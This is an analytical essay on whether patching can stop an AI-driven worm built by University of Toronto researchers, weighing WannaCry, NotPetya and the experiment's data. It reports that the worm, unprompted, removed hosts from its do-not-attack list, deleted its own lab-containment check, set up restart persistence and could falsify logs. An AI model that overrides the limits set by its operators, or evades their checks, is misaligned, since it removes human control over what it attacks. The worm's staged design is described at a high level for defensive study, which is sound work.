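# Can patching stop an AI-driven worm? The argument over the University of Toronto prototype of June 2026

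## Who said it, and how patches stopped earlier worms

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. On 25 June 2026 the science news site Live Science reported on a new kind of laboratory worm under the headline *You can't patch your way out of it*. Researchers led from the University of Toronto had connected a freely downloadable AI model to software that scans networks, and the worm used the model to work out a separate attack for each machine it met. Over a week it copied itself to roughly 62% of a simulated company network. According to the headline, installing software updates can't keep such a worm out.

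The sentence in that headline came from Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity at the Open Institute of Technology, who spoke to Live Science as an outside commentator rather than one of the researchers. He argued that the worm "doesn't rely on a single vulnerability class". A worm built around one flaw runs out of targets once everyone has repaired that flaw, but Vazdar said this one reasons its way to a different flaw: "Patch one hole, and it finds another." Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University in Nashville, took a different view in the same article and listed prompt patching among the useful defences, along with strong passwords and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to the password).

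CleverHans Lab is a laboratory at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, not a cybersecurity firm, as the Live Science article describes it. Its head, Nicolas Papernot, supervised the study. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model. The article wrongly says it means that the training data is public.

### What the researchers claimed

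In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) make a claim that sounds like Vazdar's but is weaker. They write that repairing one weakness may close one path but "does not protect against the full class of strategies" open to the worm. On the project's web page, they say that defenders can stop a traditional worm by patching the specific flaw it exploits, but that theirs "cannot be stopped this way". Both statements are about repairing a single flaw, so neither covers a network whose owner has repaired everything there is to repair.

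Even if no single patch stops the worm, all the patches together might. "Patch one hole, and it finds another" is true only while there is another hole to find, and the Toronto worm does not discover unknown flaws. It uses known flaws and familiar mistakes, and any one machine has a limited number of these.

Papernot's own advice fits the weaker claim. In the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, Papernot tells people to keep their devices up to date and adds, "Every door you close is one less way in". Someone who thought patching was futile would be unlikely to give that advice. Papernot also says there that "no system is immune to this threat", which is a much stronger claim. The experiment cannot support it, because the researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine the worm was set to attack, so they never tested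 it on a machine with nothing left to exploit.

The same announcement contains a better argument for Vazdar's sentence, if "patch" is used in the narrow sense of an update from a software maker that removes a particular flaw. Some of the openings the worm uses are weak passwords and careless setups, which no maker can repair by sending out an update. A server can have every available patch installed and still use the administrator password it shipped with. Changing that password would fix the weakness without being a patch in this sense. This is good support for the claim that patches alone will not keep this worm out. Guan and colleagues do not make the much larger claim that repairing weaknesses in general will not keep it out.

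### WannaCry

Most people who say that patches stop worms have WannaCry in mind, which in May 2017 locked the files on infected machines and demanded a ransom. It spread through a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. It could target any host, meaning any machine on a network from a server to a camera, that ran an affected version of that service.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* recounts that the US National Security Agency had a working method of attacking the flaw, and that someone stole it. While the agency could use the flaw and Microsoft had no patch for it, it was a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a patch ready. Installing every update on the day it appears does not protect a user against a zero-day.

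That situation ended on 14 March 2017, when Microsoft released a patch. From then on, a computer was at risk only until someone installed it. News of the theft came out about a month after the patch, so anyone who had updated promptly was already protected. The flaw is also published in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, as CVE-2017-0144.

Many people had still not installed the patch when WannaCry broke out on Friday 12 May, 59 days after its release. The worm hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack's effect on England's health service by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. It locked 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, out of their devices. Another 46 trusts were not counted as infected but reported disruption, in some cases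 because they had shut down their systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

Patched machines were safe from the exploit because the patch removed the flaw it used. An infected host tried to connect to other machines through the port that Windows file sharing uses, and where it found the flaw, it used the stolen method to get in. On a patched host, the same traffic achieved nothing. In *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017), published during the outbreak, Microsoft told customers who had installed the March update that they were protected "against attacks on this vulnerability". But the update could not stop people from opening malicious email attachments, which Microsoft had also seen in some attacks.

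The National Audit Office found that every NHS organisation infected by WannaCry had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped patching, and the company released a patch for it only after the outbreak began. Some of the XP machines were inside MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves because the vendor managed the software.

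Registering a web domain, rather than patching, halted the WannaCry outbreak on 12 May. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is an account by Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who registered it (not the Bob Hutchins in Live Science). Hutchins ran a sample of the worm that afternoon, noticed that it tried to contact a domain nobody owned, and registered the domain, a routine step in his work tracking infections. WannaCry contacted the domain before locking any files, and quit only if the domain answered. The registration therefore stopped new infections everywhere, though this became clear only that evening, after a brief scare that it had made things worse.

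Hutchins thought the worm's authors had meant the check to detect researchers, not as an off switch. Researchers study malicious software in sealed test environments, some of which answer every web request, so an answer from a domain that should not exist would suggest that someone was examining the worm. The remedy worked only against that version. Hutchins warned that anyone could delete the check and release the worm again, so people should patch at once. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44% of family doctors' practices in England had applied the necessary patches, mainly as protection against a new version.

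The National Audit Office reported that organisations could also have guarded against infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls, whether or not they had patched. Trusts could have protected their old XP machines by isolating them from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to carry results around by hand. A file-sharing service that strangers can reach from the internet and a default password are both examples of general weaknesses, which are recurring types of mistake that specialists catalogue in the Common Weakness Enumeration. There may be no patch for a general weakness, because often the software is working as its maker intended and the fault is in how someone set it up.

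### NotPetya and the Morris worm

Guan and colleagues write that, unlike their worm, every earlier worm carried a fixed set of vulnerabilities that its authors chose in advance, so patching that set has "sufficed to interrupt their spread". This describes WannaCry fairly well, assuming the patch would have been enough had people installed it, but it does not describe NotPetya, which they mention in the same paragraph.

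NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, fifteen weeks after the March patch and less than seven weeks after WannaCry had given everyone a reason to install it. CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, the US cybersecurity agency's alert, traces it to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for tax accounting. Intruders had got into the development systems of M.E.Doc's maker by 14 April. Customers then installed what looked like an ordinary update, and the update started the worm. For those customers, keeping software up to date was how the trouble began. (Microsoft regarded attacks of this type as a small share of break-ins, so this is a poor argument against updating.)

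Once inside an organisation, NotPetya could spread in two ways. It attacked the Windows file-sharing service with the WannaCry exploit and a related one, both of which the March patch blocked. It also stole credentials, the login details that an infected machine held in memory for logged-on users. With these it could sign in to another machine as a legitimate user and start itself there using Windows' own remote administration tools. This second method worked even on fully patched machines because it didn't need a software flaw.

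CISA judged that credential theft was in most cases the more effective of NotPetya's two ways of spreading. Microsoft reached the same view from the incidents it had investigated. Its *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) described one organisation that NotPetya infected throughout, even though 97% of its machines had the March patch.

That figure is directly relevant, but it covers only one unnamed organisation, and Microsoft gives little more detail about it. The unpatched 3% may have helped the worm spread, but patching those machines too would probably not have saved the organisation. The first infection came from a software update and most of the later ones from stolen logins, and the March patch protected against neither.

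Microsoft also suggested why NotPetya spread mostly by using credentials. Organisations had probably rushed to install the March patch after WannaCry, which left fewer machines open to the exploits. If so, the patch closed the route it was meant to close, and the worm spread by the other one. Vazdar said nearly the same of the Toronto worm, though NotPetya came nine years earlier and used no AI. Unlike the Toronto worm, NotPetya did not have to find its second route, because its developers had built it in.

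The earlier Morris worm also used several methods to spread. A Cornell graduate student released it in November 1988, and it disrupted much of the early internet. It is usually described as having combined flaws in two common network programs with guessed passwords and with logins that machines accepted from one another on trust. Patches could fix the flaws in the two programs, but they could not stop the worm from guessing weak passwords.

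So patching was never quite a complete answer to earlier worms, although the contrast with AI worms suggests it was. Guan and colleagues partly concede this later in their paper, where they note that traditional worms have also targeted fixed misconfigurations. Their contrast still holds in that the earlier worms' targets were fixed. NotPetya used a short list of methods, which analysts could find in its code and defenders could then work through. CISA's advice roughly followed this approach, telling organisations to install the March patch, restrict administrator rights, stop workstations from connecting directly to one another, and divide up the network. Microsoft added that blocking the remote administration tools would be a mistake, since IT departments need at least one of them and an intruder with a working login can easily switch to another, and that organisations should concentrate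 on protecting credentials. A worm that composes its attacks as it goes carries no complete list of that kind, so defenders have to look for whatever is wrong with their own machines, which takes longer.

Their flaws are mostly old, however. Guan and colleagues planted the flaw that WannaCry used on their test network, along with default passwords and badly built web services, and their prototype uses no zero-days. Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) described such attackers as getting in without already-known exploits, which is true only in a limited sense. Nobody publishes a ready-made exploit for one company's badly written login page, so the worm has to devise its own, but security teams have known about that kind of mistake for decades.

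## What the Toronto researchers built and measured

The Toronto worm has two parts, a language model and the software that uses it. Guan and colleagues withhold the model's name to avoid helping anyone copy the worm, but they say it is an open-weight model from 2025 that they did not train further. With its parameters stored at reduced precision, the model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models) with 80 gigabytes of memory.

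Few home or office computers have a GPU with that much memory, though Live Science reports that such a model can run "on normal computers". Data-centre GPUs with that much memory cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each.

The software around the model divides an attack into stages. The worm surveys the network, picks a host and looks for a foothold (an initial way to run commands there, often with limited rights). If the foothold doesn't give it administrator control, the worm tries to gain it, a stage called privilege escalation. It then copies itself to the host and starts the copy. The model gets a limited number of steps at each stage, and if it uses them up on one host, the worm moves on to another.

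Copies of the worm share what they find, so a password found on one machine is soon available to all of them. The store of notes and passwords grows, but the model's parameters never change. This is the only sense in which the worm "learns as it spreads", a phrase from the headline of Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

A camera or a printer cannot run a model of this size, so on such devices the worm runs only the lighter software and sends its queries to an infected machine with a suitable GPU. Tom Vazdar explained this correctly to Live Science but then said loosely that a camera "becomes a thinking node in the attack network", although the reasoning happens on the GPU machine.

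Much of the worm's ability comes from the software around the model rather than the model itself. During development the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install new copies of the worm, so the researchers wrote ready-made routines for that job and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. They argue that the design of the surrounding software now limits attacks of this kind more than the model's ability does. If so, downloading the free model is easier than building the software around it. The researchers have not released their software, so a criminal would have to write an equivalent from scratch. They are setting up a way for vetted defensive researchers to request it.

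### The test network

The researchers' simulated company, FakeCorp, had 33 hosts, all virtual machines. Twenty-five were Linux servers and workstations, five of which counted as having GPUs. Four ran server editions of Windows, and four small Linux systems stood in for connected devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor.

The researchers planted a mix of published flaws and general weaknesses, chosen from three standard references: the US government's catalogue of flaws under active attack, a widely used list of the most common mistakes in web applications, and a catalogue of intruders' techniques. Each weakness is therefore realistic on its own.

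For at least two hosts, the researchers gave the worm a working login with limited rights, so it only had to escalate its privileges. For five others, the route they planted was a login stored on another host, which the worm had to find first.

Every host on FakeCorp's network could reach every other host. The network had no endpoint detection (software on each host that watches for suspicious behaviour and can block it), no antivirus and no active firewall. Guan and colleagues call it a "worst-case flat network", and outside critics have stressed the missing defences.

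The worm did not conceal its activity either. The researchers gave it no means of covering its tracks, partly to limit what others could do with their design. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper about hidden compromises in AI agents, therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence "for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation". That seems fair, since the researchers never instructed the worm to stay hidden.

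Because the worm gains administrator control of the machines it infects, the researchers put the barriers that isolated FakeCorp outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. These barriers held throughout, although the worm several times edited its own code without being told to. In some cases it removed a host from a list of machines it was not supposed to attack, and in others it deleted a check meant to stop it from starting outside the laboratory. The security news site The Hacker News reported that the prototype had no persistence mechanisms, meaning ways of surviving removal. The researchers had built none in, but in two runs the worm arranged for a copy of itself to restart after a shutdown.

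Because the worm could rewrite its own code, it could also falsify its logs. After each run, the researchers therefore inspected every host directly for running copies of the worm and signs of administrator control, and they reported only results on which the logs and inspections agreed.

### How much of the network fell

Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times. Each run started with one copy of the worm on one machine and lasted seven days, with no human help. On average, a run ended like this:

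| Outcome | Hosts (mean per run) | Share of all 33 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm had correctly identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm had gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm had started a new copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The 62% in the news reports comes from the last row. The researchers also give a takeover rate of 73.8%. This matches 23.1 out of 31.3, so they seem to have counted only hosts whose weakness the worm had identified. The Hacker News describes the figure as roughly three-quarters of the hosts the worm "actively targeted", which is slightly different because the worm could target a host without identifying its weakness. The share of the whole network taken over was 23.1 out of 33, or 70%.

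Even in these conditions, the worm failed to compromise about ten hosts per run. It compromised two of the 33 hosts only once each in 15 runs, so it can have taken over the whole network in at most one run, although the University of Toronto says in its announcement that a worm like this can "seize control of an entire network".

The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network, because it queried the model hundreds of times for each target, whereas an older worm would have replayed a prepared attack. The number of infected hosts rose at a roughly steady rate, then levelled off as only the hard targets remained. Worms usually speed up as they multiply, because every new copy looks for victims. This one did not, perhaps because all the copies in a run shared the same fixed supply of computing power. By the end, the chain of infection was five generations long on average,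 and it reached seven in two runs.

### Success per attempt

The researchers also counted individual attempts, each by one copy of the worm on one host. The worm correctly identified the weakness in 82% of attempts. A second language model judged the answers, because the worm described weaknesses in its own words. When one copy misidentified a host's weakness, a later copy often got it right, so by the end of the week the worm had correctly identified the weakness in 95% of hosts.

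Guan and colleagues report that exploitation, the step from knowing the weakness to having administrator control, succeeded 44% of the time "over all attempts". But their published results for each host add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%.

| Type of host | Hosts | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux servers and workstations | 25 | 765 | 256 | 33% |
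| Windows servers | 4 | 140 | 31 | 22% |
| Connected devices | 4 | 91 | 50 | 55% |
| All | 33 | 996 | 337 | 34% |

The 44% probably leaves out attempts in which the worm never identified the weakness. If the worm identified it in 82% of attempts and 44% of those succeeded, the overall rate would be 36%, close to 34%. The researchers don't explain this, and the numbers don't match exactly. The 337 successes average 22.5 hosts per run instead of 23.1. For most hosts, the listed success rate is also higher than the listed successes and attempts imply. On the machine with the WannaCry flaw, the worm succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, or 27%, but the listed rate is 38.1%. The researchers mention one complication, a set-up error that made one host impossible to exploit in ten of the 15 runs. The published data allow little more than a rough estimate that one attempt in three ended in full control.

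Averaged across hosts, exploitation succeeded 52% of the time for published flaws and 55% for general weaknesses. Both rates are higher than the overall 44% because they count each host once, however often the worm attacked it. The overall rate gives more weight to the hardest hosts, which absorbed dozens of failed attempts. The closeness of the two averages is what matters for the argument about patching. The worm did about as well against badly configured machines, where it had no published exploit to start from, as it did against published flaws.

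The worm did worst on Windows. The researchers think this is because most of the material on Windows administration in models' training data is written for people who click through menus. Four Windows hosts are too few to say much. But many offices run mostly Windows desktops, and FakeCorp had none, so its averages may overstate how well the worm would do in those offices.

In 66% of the unsuccessful exploitation attempts, the worm found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique but made mistakes in the attack code. In another 25%, it looked for the right kind of weakness but could not find its exact location. Guan and colleagues expect both problems to shrink as models get better at writing code, which seems likely.

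The worm compensated for bad code by retrying. It failed in 53 of 54 attempts on the host with the flaw behind the 2017 Equifax data breach, but compromised another host on the first attempt in all 15 runs. Fifteen hosts, nearly half the network, were each compromised in at least 13 of the 15 runs. Most of the variation between runs came from the other hosts.

### Flaws newer than the model

The researchers also tested whether the worm could exploit flaws disclosed after its language model's training had ended. They set up three hosts with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. One flaw was in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, and the other two were in the core of Linux.

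The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these hosts, or 61%, compared with 32% on the other thirty hosts. It therefore did nearly twice as well with flaws that could not have been in its training data. One reason may be that the two Linux flaws are unusually reliable to exploit. Together they account for 28 of the 41 successes, in 40 attempts. Both flaws only let the worm escalate its privileges, so it first had to get in with a login from another machine.

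The worm got its information about these flaws from documents that the researchers had placed in its reference library. For the two Linux flaws, a single document with published attack instructions was enough. FakeCorp had no live internet connection, only a stored collection of software packages that simulated one. The test therefore shows that the worm can follow new instructions without retraining, once it has them. The worm did not have to notice a new flaw, find a reliable account of it or discard a bad one. Guan and colleagues write that the prototype can take in new flaws "within hours of disclosure". That is plausible, because adding a document to a library is quick, but they did not time it, and somebody or something would have to keep the library up to date.

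### Running on stolen processors

In the 15 main runs, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside FakeCorp, because the laboratory's 30 GPUs were too few to equip 15 simulated companies running side by side. The claim that the worm costs its owner nothing to run depends on its using victims' GPUs instead. When the worm captured a host that counted as having a GPU, it launched extra copies of itself there, but the model stayed in the pool. The researchers acknowledge that this setup may have made the worm look faster than it would be for an attacker who began with a single suitable machine.

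It also affects their claim that the worm has no single point of failure. In the main runs, each copy sent its queries back along the chain of infection to the starting machine, which passed them on to the pool. Unplugging that machine would have cut off the reasoning of every copy. The main runs could not test the claim because it applies to the full design, in which captured GPUs take over from one another.

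The researchers tested the missing step in a separate experiment. They gave the worm administrator logins for the five GPU hosts, this time with real GPUs attached, and had it install the model and start a copy of itself that used the model. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), while ordinary copying, without the model, worked in 30 of 32 on the same machines. Most of the difference came from difficulty getting the model's supporting software to run, which better preparation would probably fix. The worm has therefore spread using borrowed GPUs and set itself up on captured ones, but not yet in the same run.

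One run, which the researchers left out of their results, suggests that a worm like this could be hard to remove. They had accidentally packaged a file of FakeCorp's administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found the file, shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down every copy they knew of but missed one, which spread through the network again.

It is unclear how many suitable GPUs a real worm would find. Guan and colleagues divide the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue by a typical price and estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs have shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory. That revenue includes networking equipment, so the estimate is probably high, though the total must still be in the millions. Many of those GPUs are in large data centres, and an ordinary company with 33 machines is unlikely to own five.

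Later work suggests that a worm might manage without them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic with small models on cheap household devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers ran a small model, slowly, by splitting it across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. They also released a worm on eight simulated devices. Only a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not carry them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected them to catch up by the end of 2026.

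Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the target devices in that test required no password. The result is therefore limited evidence about breaking in, which the Toronto runs did test. It is more useful as evidence that a worm could carry its own model onto cheap hardware, though only the larger model succeeded.

### What no run tested

Every host had a planted weakness, so the worm never had to search for a weak machine among healthy ones. When it failed to identify the weakness, it had often proposed one that did not exist or focused on a harmless service. On a healthy machine, every weakness it proposed would be a mistake of this kind, and it could waste a great deal of time on them. The 82% detection rate does not show how much time, because every host tested had a weakness to detect.

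The researchers do not report running a conventional worm for comparison. A worm with ready-made exploits for FakeCorp's published flaws would presumably have compromised some of the same hosts, and much faster. Guan and colleagues argue that turning a library of exploits into a dependable worm takes a lot of engineering, and they found that their own worm did about equally well with and without a standard attack toolkit. But without the comparison, the results don't show how many of the 23.1 hosts were compromised because the worm could reason.

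They tried none of the defences they recommend. The network stayed undivided, nobody watched it for intruders, and nobody responded to the attack.

Above all, the researchers did not patch anything, change a password or make any other fix in any run. FakeCorp's inventory has one planted attack chain per host, sometimes with two links, a foothold and then a privilege escalation. So the worm was never tested on a host where one planted route was closed and another was open, which is the situation Vazdar describes in "Patch one hole, and it finds another." The experiment showed that the worm can use one weakness on one machine and a quite different weakness on the next.

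Breaking the attack chain on each host might have stopped the worm, but that too is a guess. Some of the systems were old enough to contain flaws that the researchers had not planted. The researchers also counted a host as taken over only when the worm had administrator control, though they note that the worm does not strictly need it to copy itself. A fix that blocked privilege escalation but left the foothold open could therefore have lowered the takeover count without keeping the worm off the machine.

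## The view that patching cannot stop such a worm

Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a nonprofit that works on AI security, made a similar argument to Tom Vazdar's. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that older worms checked a target for the one bug they knew about, while this one can "just try to hack it with any bug that it can find". The contrast is a little too simple, because the Morris worm used several methods. The article also lists Heartbleed among past worms, but Heartbleed was a flaw in encryption software.

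Sagan (2026), in *U of T researchers use free AI models*, quotes Papernot as telling The New York Times, "You have to have a perfectly secure system."

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, warns companies in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that patching alone is not a viable answer because it "falls apart when handling legacy systems". Adrian Cheek, a researcher at the security firm Flare, takes a view closer to Vazdar's. Cheek argues in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks* that this worm gives defenders no single flaw to patch. None of these critics tells anyone to stop patching, and McGraw's main advice is to fix software.

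### Four premises

Their remarks fit together into one argument, which rests on four premises:

1. The worm does not depend on any one flaw.
2. Some weaknesses have no patch.
3. Attackers can use a new flaw before most owners have installed the patch for it.
4. A failed attack costs the attacker almost nothing, so the worm can keep trying.

If all four are true, patching one hole leaves others open, and given enough time the worm will probably get in through one of them.

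The Toronto experiment most strongly supports the claim that the worm doesn't depend on one flaw. The same program broke into some machines through old published flaws and into others through default passwords or badly written web pages. Guan and colleagues also designed it to try different weaknesses on a single machine. After several failures in a row against one suspected weakness, the worm moves on to the next, and a separate step compares each new plan with earlier failures.

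So the worm has the mechanisms to do what Vazdar describes, but nobody repaired anything on FakeCorp. "Patch one hole, and it finds another" is therefore a reasonable inference from how the worm behaved across different machines, and a test on machines with several easy ways in would probably confirm it.

The closest thing to an observation comes from the run that the researchers excluded, in which the worm found a file of administrator passwords and used them to enter hosts that it would otherwise have had to attack through their planted weaknesses. The worm will evidently take an easier route when it finds one, though using administrator passwords does little to test its reasoning.

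Cheek also cites an episode in which copies of the worm kept failing on older systems until the copy that had launched them found the failing check and removed it. The check was the worm's own safeguard against starting outside the laboratory, and it misfired on two operating systems. Cheek concludes that blocking one way in is no protection against such an attacker, but the worm had already broken into those hosts. The episode shows that it can debug itself, which is a different skill from getting past a repaired weakness.

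Some weaknesses have no patch, and this was true long before the experiment. One FakeCorp server had a backup script that ran with full administrator rights and that ordinary users could edit. Another accepted commands from anyone through a service for managing software containers. In both cases the software was working as its makers intended. The experiment's new finding is that the worm exploited configuration mistakes like these about as often as published flaws.

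Legacy systems lack patches because the maker has stopped issuing them or the owner cannot safely install them. Forrester suggests using "virtual patching" where possible to block attacks before they reach the flaw. An owner can also correct a script or put a password on an open service. Missing patches therefore limit what patching can do, but the weaknesses may still be fixable.

The evidence on new flaws is mixed. The worm exploited three flaws newer than its model, but only with instructions that the researchers had supplied. The better evidence comes from outside the experiment. Someone published a working exploit for one of the three, a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag, before most versions of Linux had a patch, so for a time the owners of those systems had no patch to install.

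A patch can also help attackers. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that AI systems are good at working backwards from an update to the flaw it repairs, so attacks can begin as soon as the update is released. He agrees with Microsoft that the time available for patching has shrunk to "immediately". The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its network, so an owner who patched within a day or two could still have protected many machines after the worm got in.

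Retrying clearly helped the worm, since only about one attempt in three succeeded and it still took over 70% of hosts in a week. Cheek expects the success rate to rise with better models. But retrying did little against some hosts. The worm made 54 attempts on the host with the flaw from the Equifax breach, or between three and four per run, and captured it in one of the 15 runs. At the worm's average success rate, that many attempts should have captured the host in 11 or 12 runs. A failed attack can also leave the target service broken or unresponsive, which Guan and colleagues list among the causes of later failures.

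### Several ways into one machine

Simple probability shows why an attacker with several options is hard to shut out. Suppose a host has *m* ways in, and each works for the worm with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the worm gets in with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

| Ways in still open | Chance the host falls if *p* = 0.3 | Chance the host falls if *p* = 0.7 |
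| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 91% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The lower value of *p* is close to the Toronto worm's success rate in a single attempt. The higher value matches the share of hosts the worm took over in a week of retrying, when each host had one planted weakness.

With *p* at 0.3, patching one of five holes lowers the risk from 83% to 76%, whereas the same patch lowers it from 30% to zero against a worm that can use only the patched flaw. These figures illustrate Vazdar's contrast, which grows as the worm improves. With *p* at 0.7, patching one hole of five makes almost no difference.

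The table also gives a reason to keep making repairs. Closing one of *m* open ways lowers the risk by *p*(1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1), which grows as *m* shrinks. With *p* at 0.3, the first of five repairs lowers the risk by 7 percentage points and the last lowers it by 30. Most of the benefit comes from the later repairs, so a defender who stops after one or two will see little benefit and may conclude that repairs are useless.

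Papernot's "perfectly secure system" makes more sense for a whole network than for one machine. If each of 33 hosts had only a 3% chance of being compromised, again independently, the chance that at least one would be compromised is 1 − 0.97^33, or 63%. Keeping a worm out of a network entirely therefore does require near-perfect security. But on average only about one host in that network would be compromised, far fewer than the 23 at FakeCorp.

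These figures all assume that weaknesses are independent, but real ones are often related. Five ways in might all require the worm to write correct Windows commands, so either all five work or none does. The risk is then 30% however many are open, and closing four of the five doesn't reduce it.

Other connections help the defender. One reused password may open several services, so changing it closes several ways in. Several footholds may lead to the same privilege-escalation flaw, and fixing it would keep the worm from gaining administrator control through any of them.

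The formula also gives every way in the same chance of success, so it misses that the effect of a patch depends a lot on which way in it closes. On FakeCorp, the worm's success rate ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the host. Suppose that one of five ways in always works and the other four each work 12.5% of the time, which keeps the average at 0.3. Closing the easy one lowers the risk from 100% to 41%, while closing any one of the others leaves it at 100%.

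The researchers planted one route into each host, so their experiment does not show how many routes an ordinary office machine has or how closely related those routes are. The table illustrates the argument and does not predict how many machines a real worm would take over.

### What each further infection costs

The premise that retries are cheap is part of a larger claim about cost. Vazdar told Live Science that the marginal cost to an attacker of compromising one more machine "drops to essentially zero", because the worm's reasoning runs on its victims' processors.

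Guan and colleagues acknowledge that older worms already spread at a marginal cost near zero. They consider the prototype new because it also tailors its attacks. Until now, attackers needed skilled people and time to fit an attack to a particular system, so they tended to save the effort for valuable targets. Older worms spread widely but could use only the methods built into them.

Cheek infers that many medium-sized organisations were safe because they weren't worth the effort, and that "being uninteresting stops protecting you". The protection Cheek describes covered more unusual weaknesses, such as a mistake in one company's own login page, which no attacker would have paid a specialist to study. It never protected anyone from an ordinary worm. WannaCry infected family doctors' practices, and Bob Hutchins told Live Science that any connected device running vulnerable software has been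 a possible target for decades.

The cost argument bears on patching because holes that nobody bothers to attack do little harm. If tailored attacks become nearly free, those holes start to matter, and *m* in the formula rises even though nothing on the machine has changed.

A machine can also be worth attacking because it gives access to others. Papernot told the University of Toronto that any connected device could serve "as a foothold to attack more valuable targets". FakeCorp partly supports this, since the planted way into five of its hosts was a login stored on another machine.

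A cost of "zero" is harder to defend when processor time is counted. The researchers' 30 GPUs served 15 runs at the same time, so each run had the equivalent of two GPUs for 168 hours, or 336 GPU-hours. An average run produced 20.4 new copies, which works out to about 16 GPU-hours per copy, including failed attempts, if the GPUs were busy throughout. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, an attacker who stole no processors would pay about $33 per machine. This is well above zero but still very little for a tailored attack.

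The attacker doesn't pay for stolen processors, but the worm still needs enough of them to spread. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers within days and needed no GPUs. To infect that many in a week at its FakeCorp rate, the Toronto worm would need about 20,000 suitable GPUs running continuously.

Whether the worm could gather these GPUs depends on how common they are. At the same rate, one GPU supports about ten infections a week. On FakeCorp, 5 of the 33 hosts counted as having a GPU, and installing the model on such a host worked 69% of the time. The worm would then gain roughly one GPU a week for each one it already had, so its computing power would double weekly. If only one machine in a hundred had a suitable GPU, its computing power would grow by about 7% a week. Each infected machine that did not supply a GPU would add another copy of the worm waiting for the same processors, so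 the attacker would still have a reason to choose targets carefully.

Several developments could loosen this limit. The researchers note on their project page that consumer devices can increasingly run language models, and the Anthropic experiments with television boxes also suggest this. Forrester worries about the "AI PC" on an employee's desk, though few of these have the memory that the Toronto model needs. Guan and colleagues add that a future worm could steal the keys that companies use to access commercial AI services. This would let it use better models without any GPUs, but the AI companies could detect the misuse and cancel the keys.

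### Three readings of the slogan

People who agree that "you can't patch your way out of it" may mean different things: that patching one flaw won't stop the worm, that installing every available patch won't, or that no amount of fixing will.

The researchers themselves say that patching one flaw won't stop the worm, and Goldman reports this accurately, keeping the words "a single flaw". The evidence for this is good, even without a test on repaired machines, because the worm used such varied weaknesses across one network that fixing one of them would not have stopped it.

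The headline and summary of 이 (2026), *패치해도 안 죽는다"...자동진화형 AI웜 등장*, a South Korean newspaper article, leave out this qualification. The headline means roughly "It doesn't die even if you patch it", and the summary presents patching in general as unable to stop the worm. This is correct if it means that a network with every available patch could still be infected wherever a machine has a weak password, a careless setup or a flaw that its maker hasn't yet repaired. Forrester's objection to patching alone also fits this reading. It leaves open how much of the network the worm would still reach, which could be anything from a few neglected machines to nearly all of it.

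The experiment does not support the claim that no programme of fixes can stop such a worm. The Toronto worm uses known flaws and familiar mistakes, so it has nothing to exploit on a host without them. A worm that discovered zero-days would be harder to stop.

The paper does point towards this stronger claim in one place, where Guan and colleagues write that surviving copies "can re-compromise remediated hosts", meaning machines already cleaned up. They saw something similar in the excluded run, when one missed copy spread through the network again. But they had only shut down the other copies, and the stolen passwords still worked. If they had changed the passwords first, the surviving copy would have needed another way in.

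A more practical argument for pessimism is that new weaknesses keep appearing. If a host acquires *r* usable weaknesses a month and its owner closes each one after an average of *T* months, an average of *rT* are open at any time. Suppose a host acquires an average of one a month, at random times, and each stays open for a month. About 37% of hosts would then have no open weakness at a given moment. If owners closed each weakness within a week on average, about 79% would have none. That falls short of Papernot's perfect security, but it would leave the worm far fewer machines to attack.

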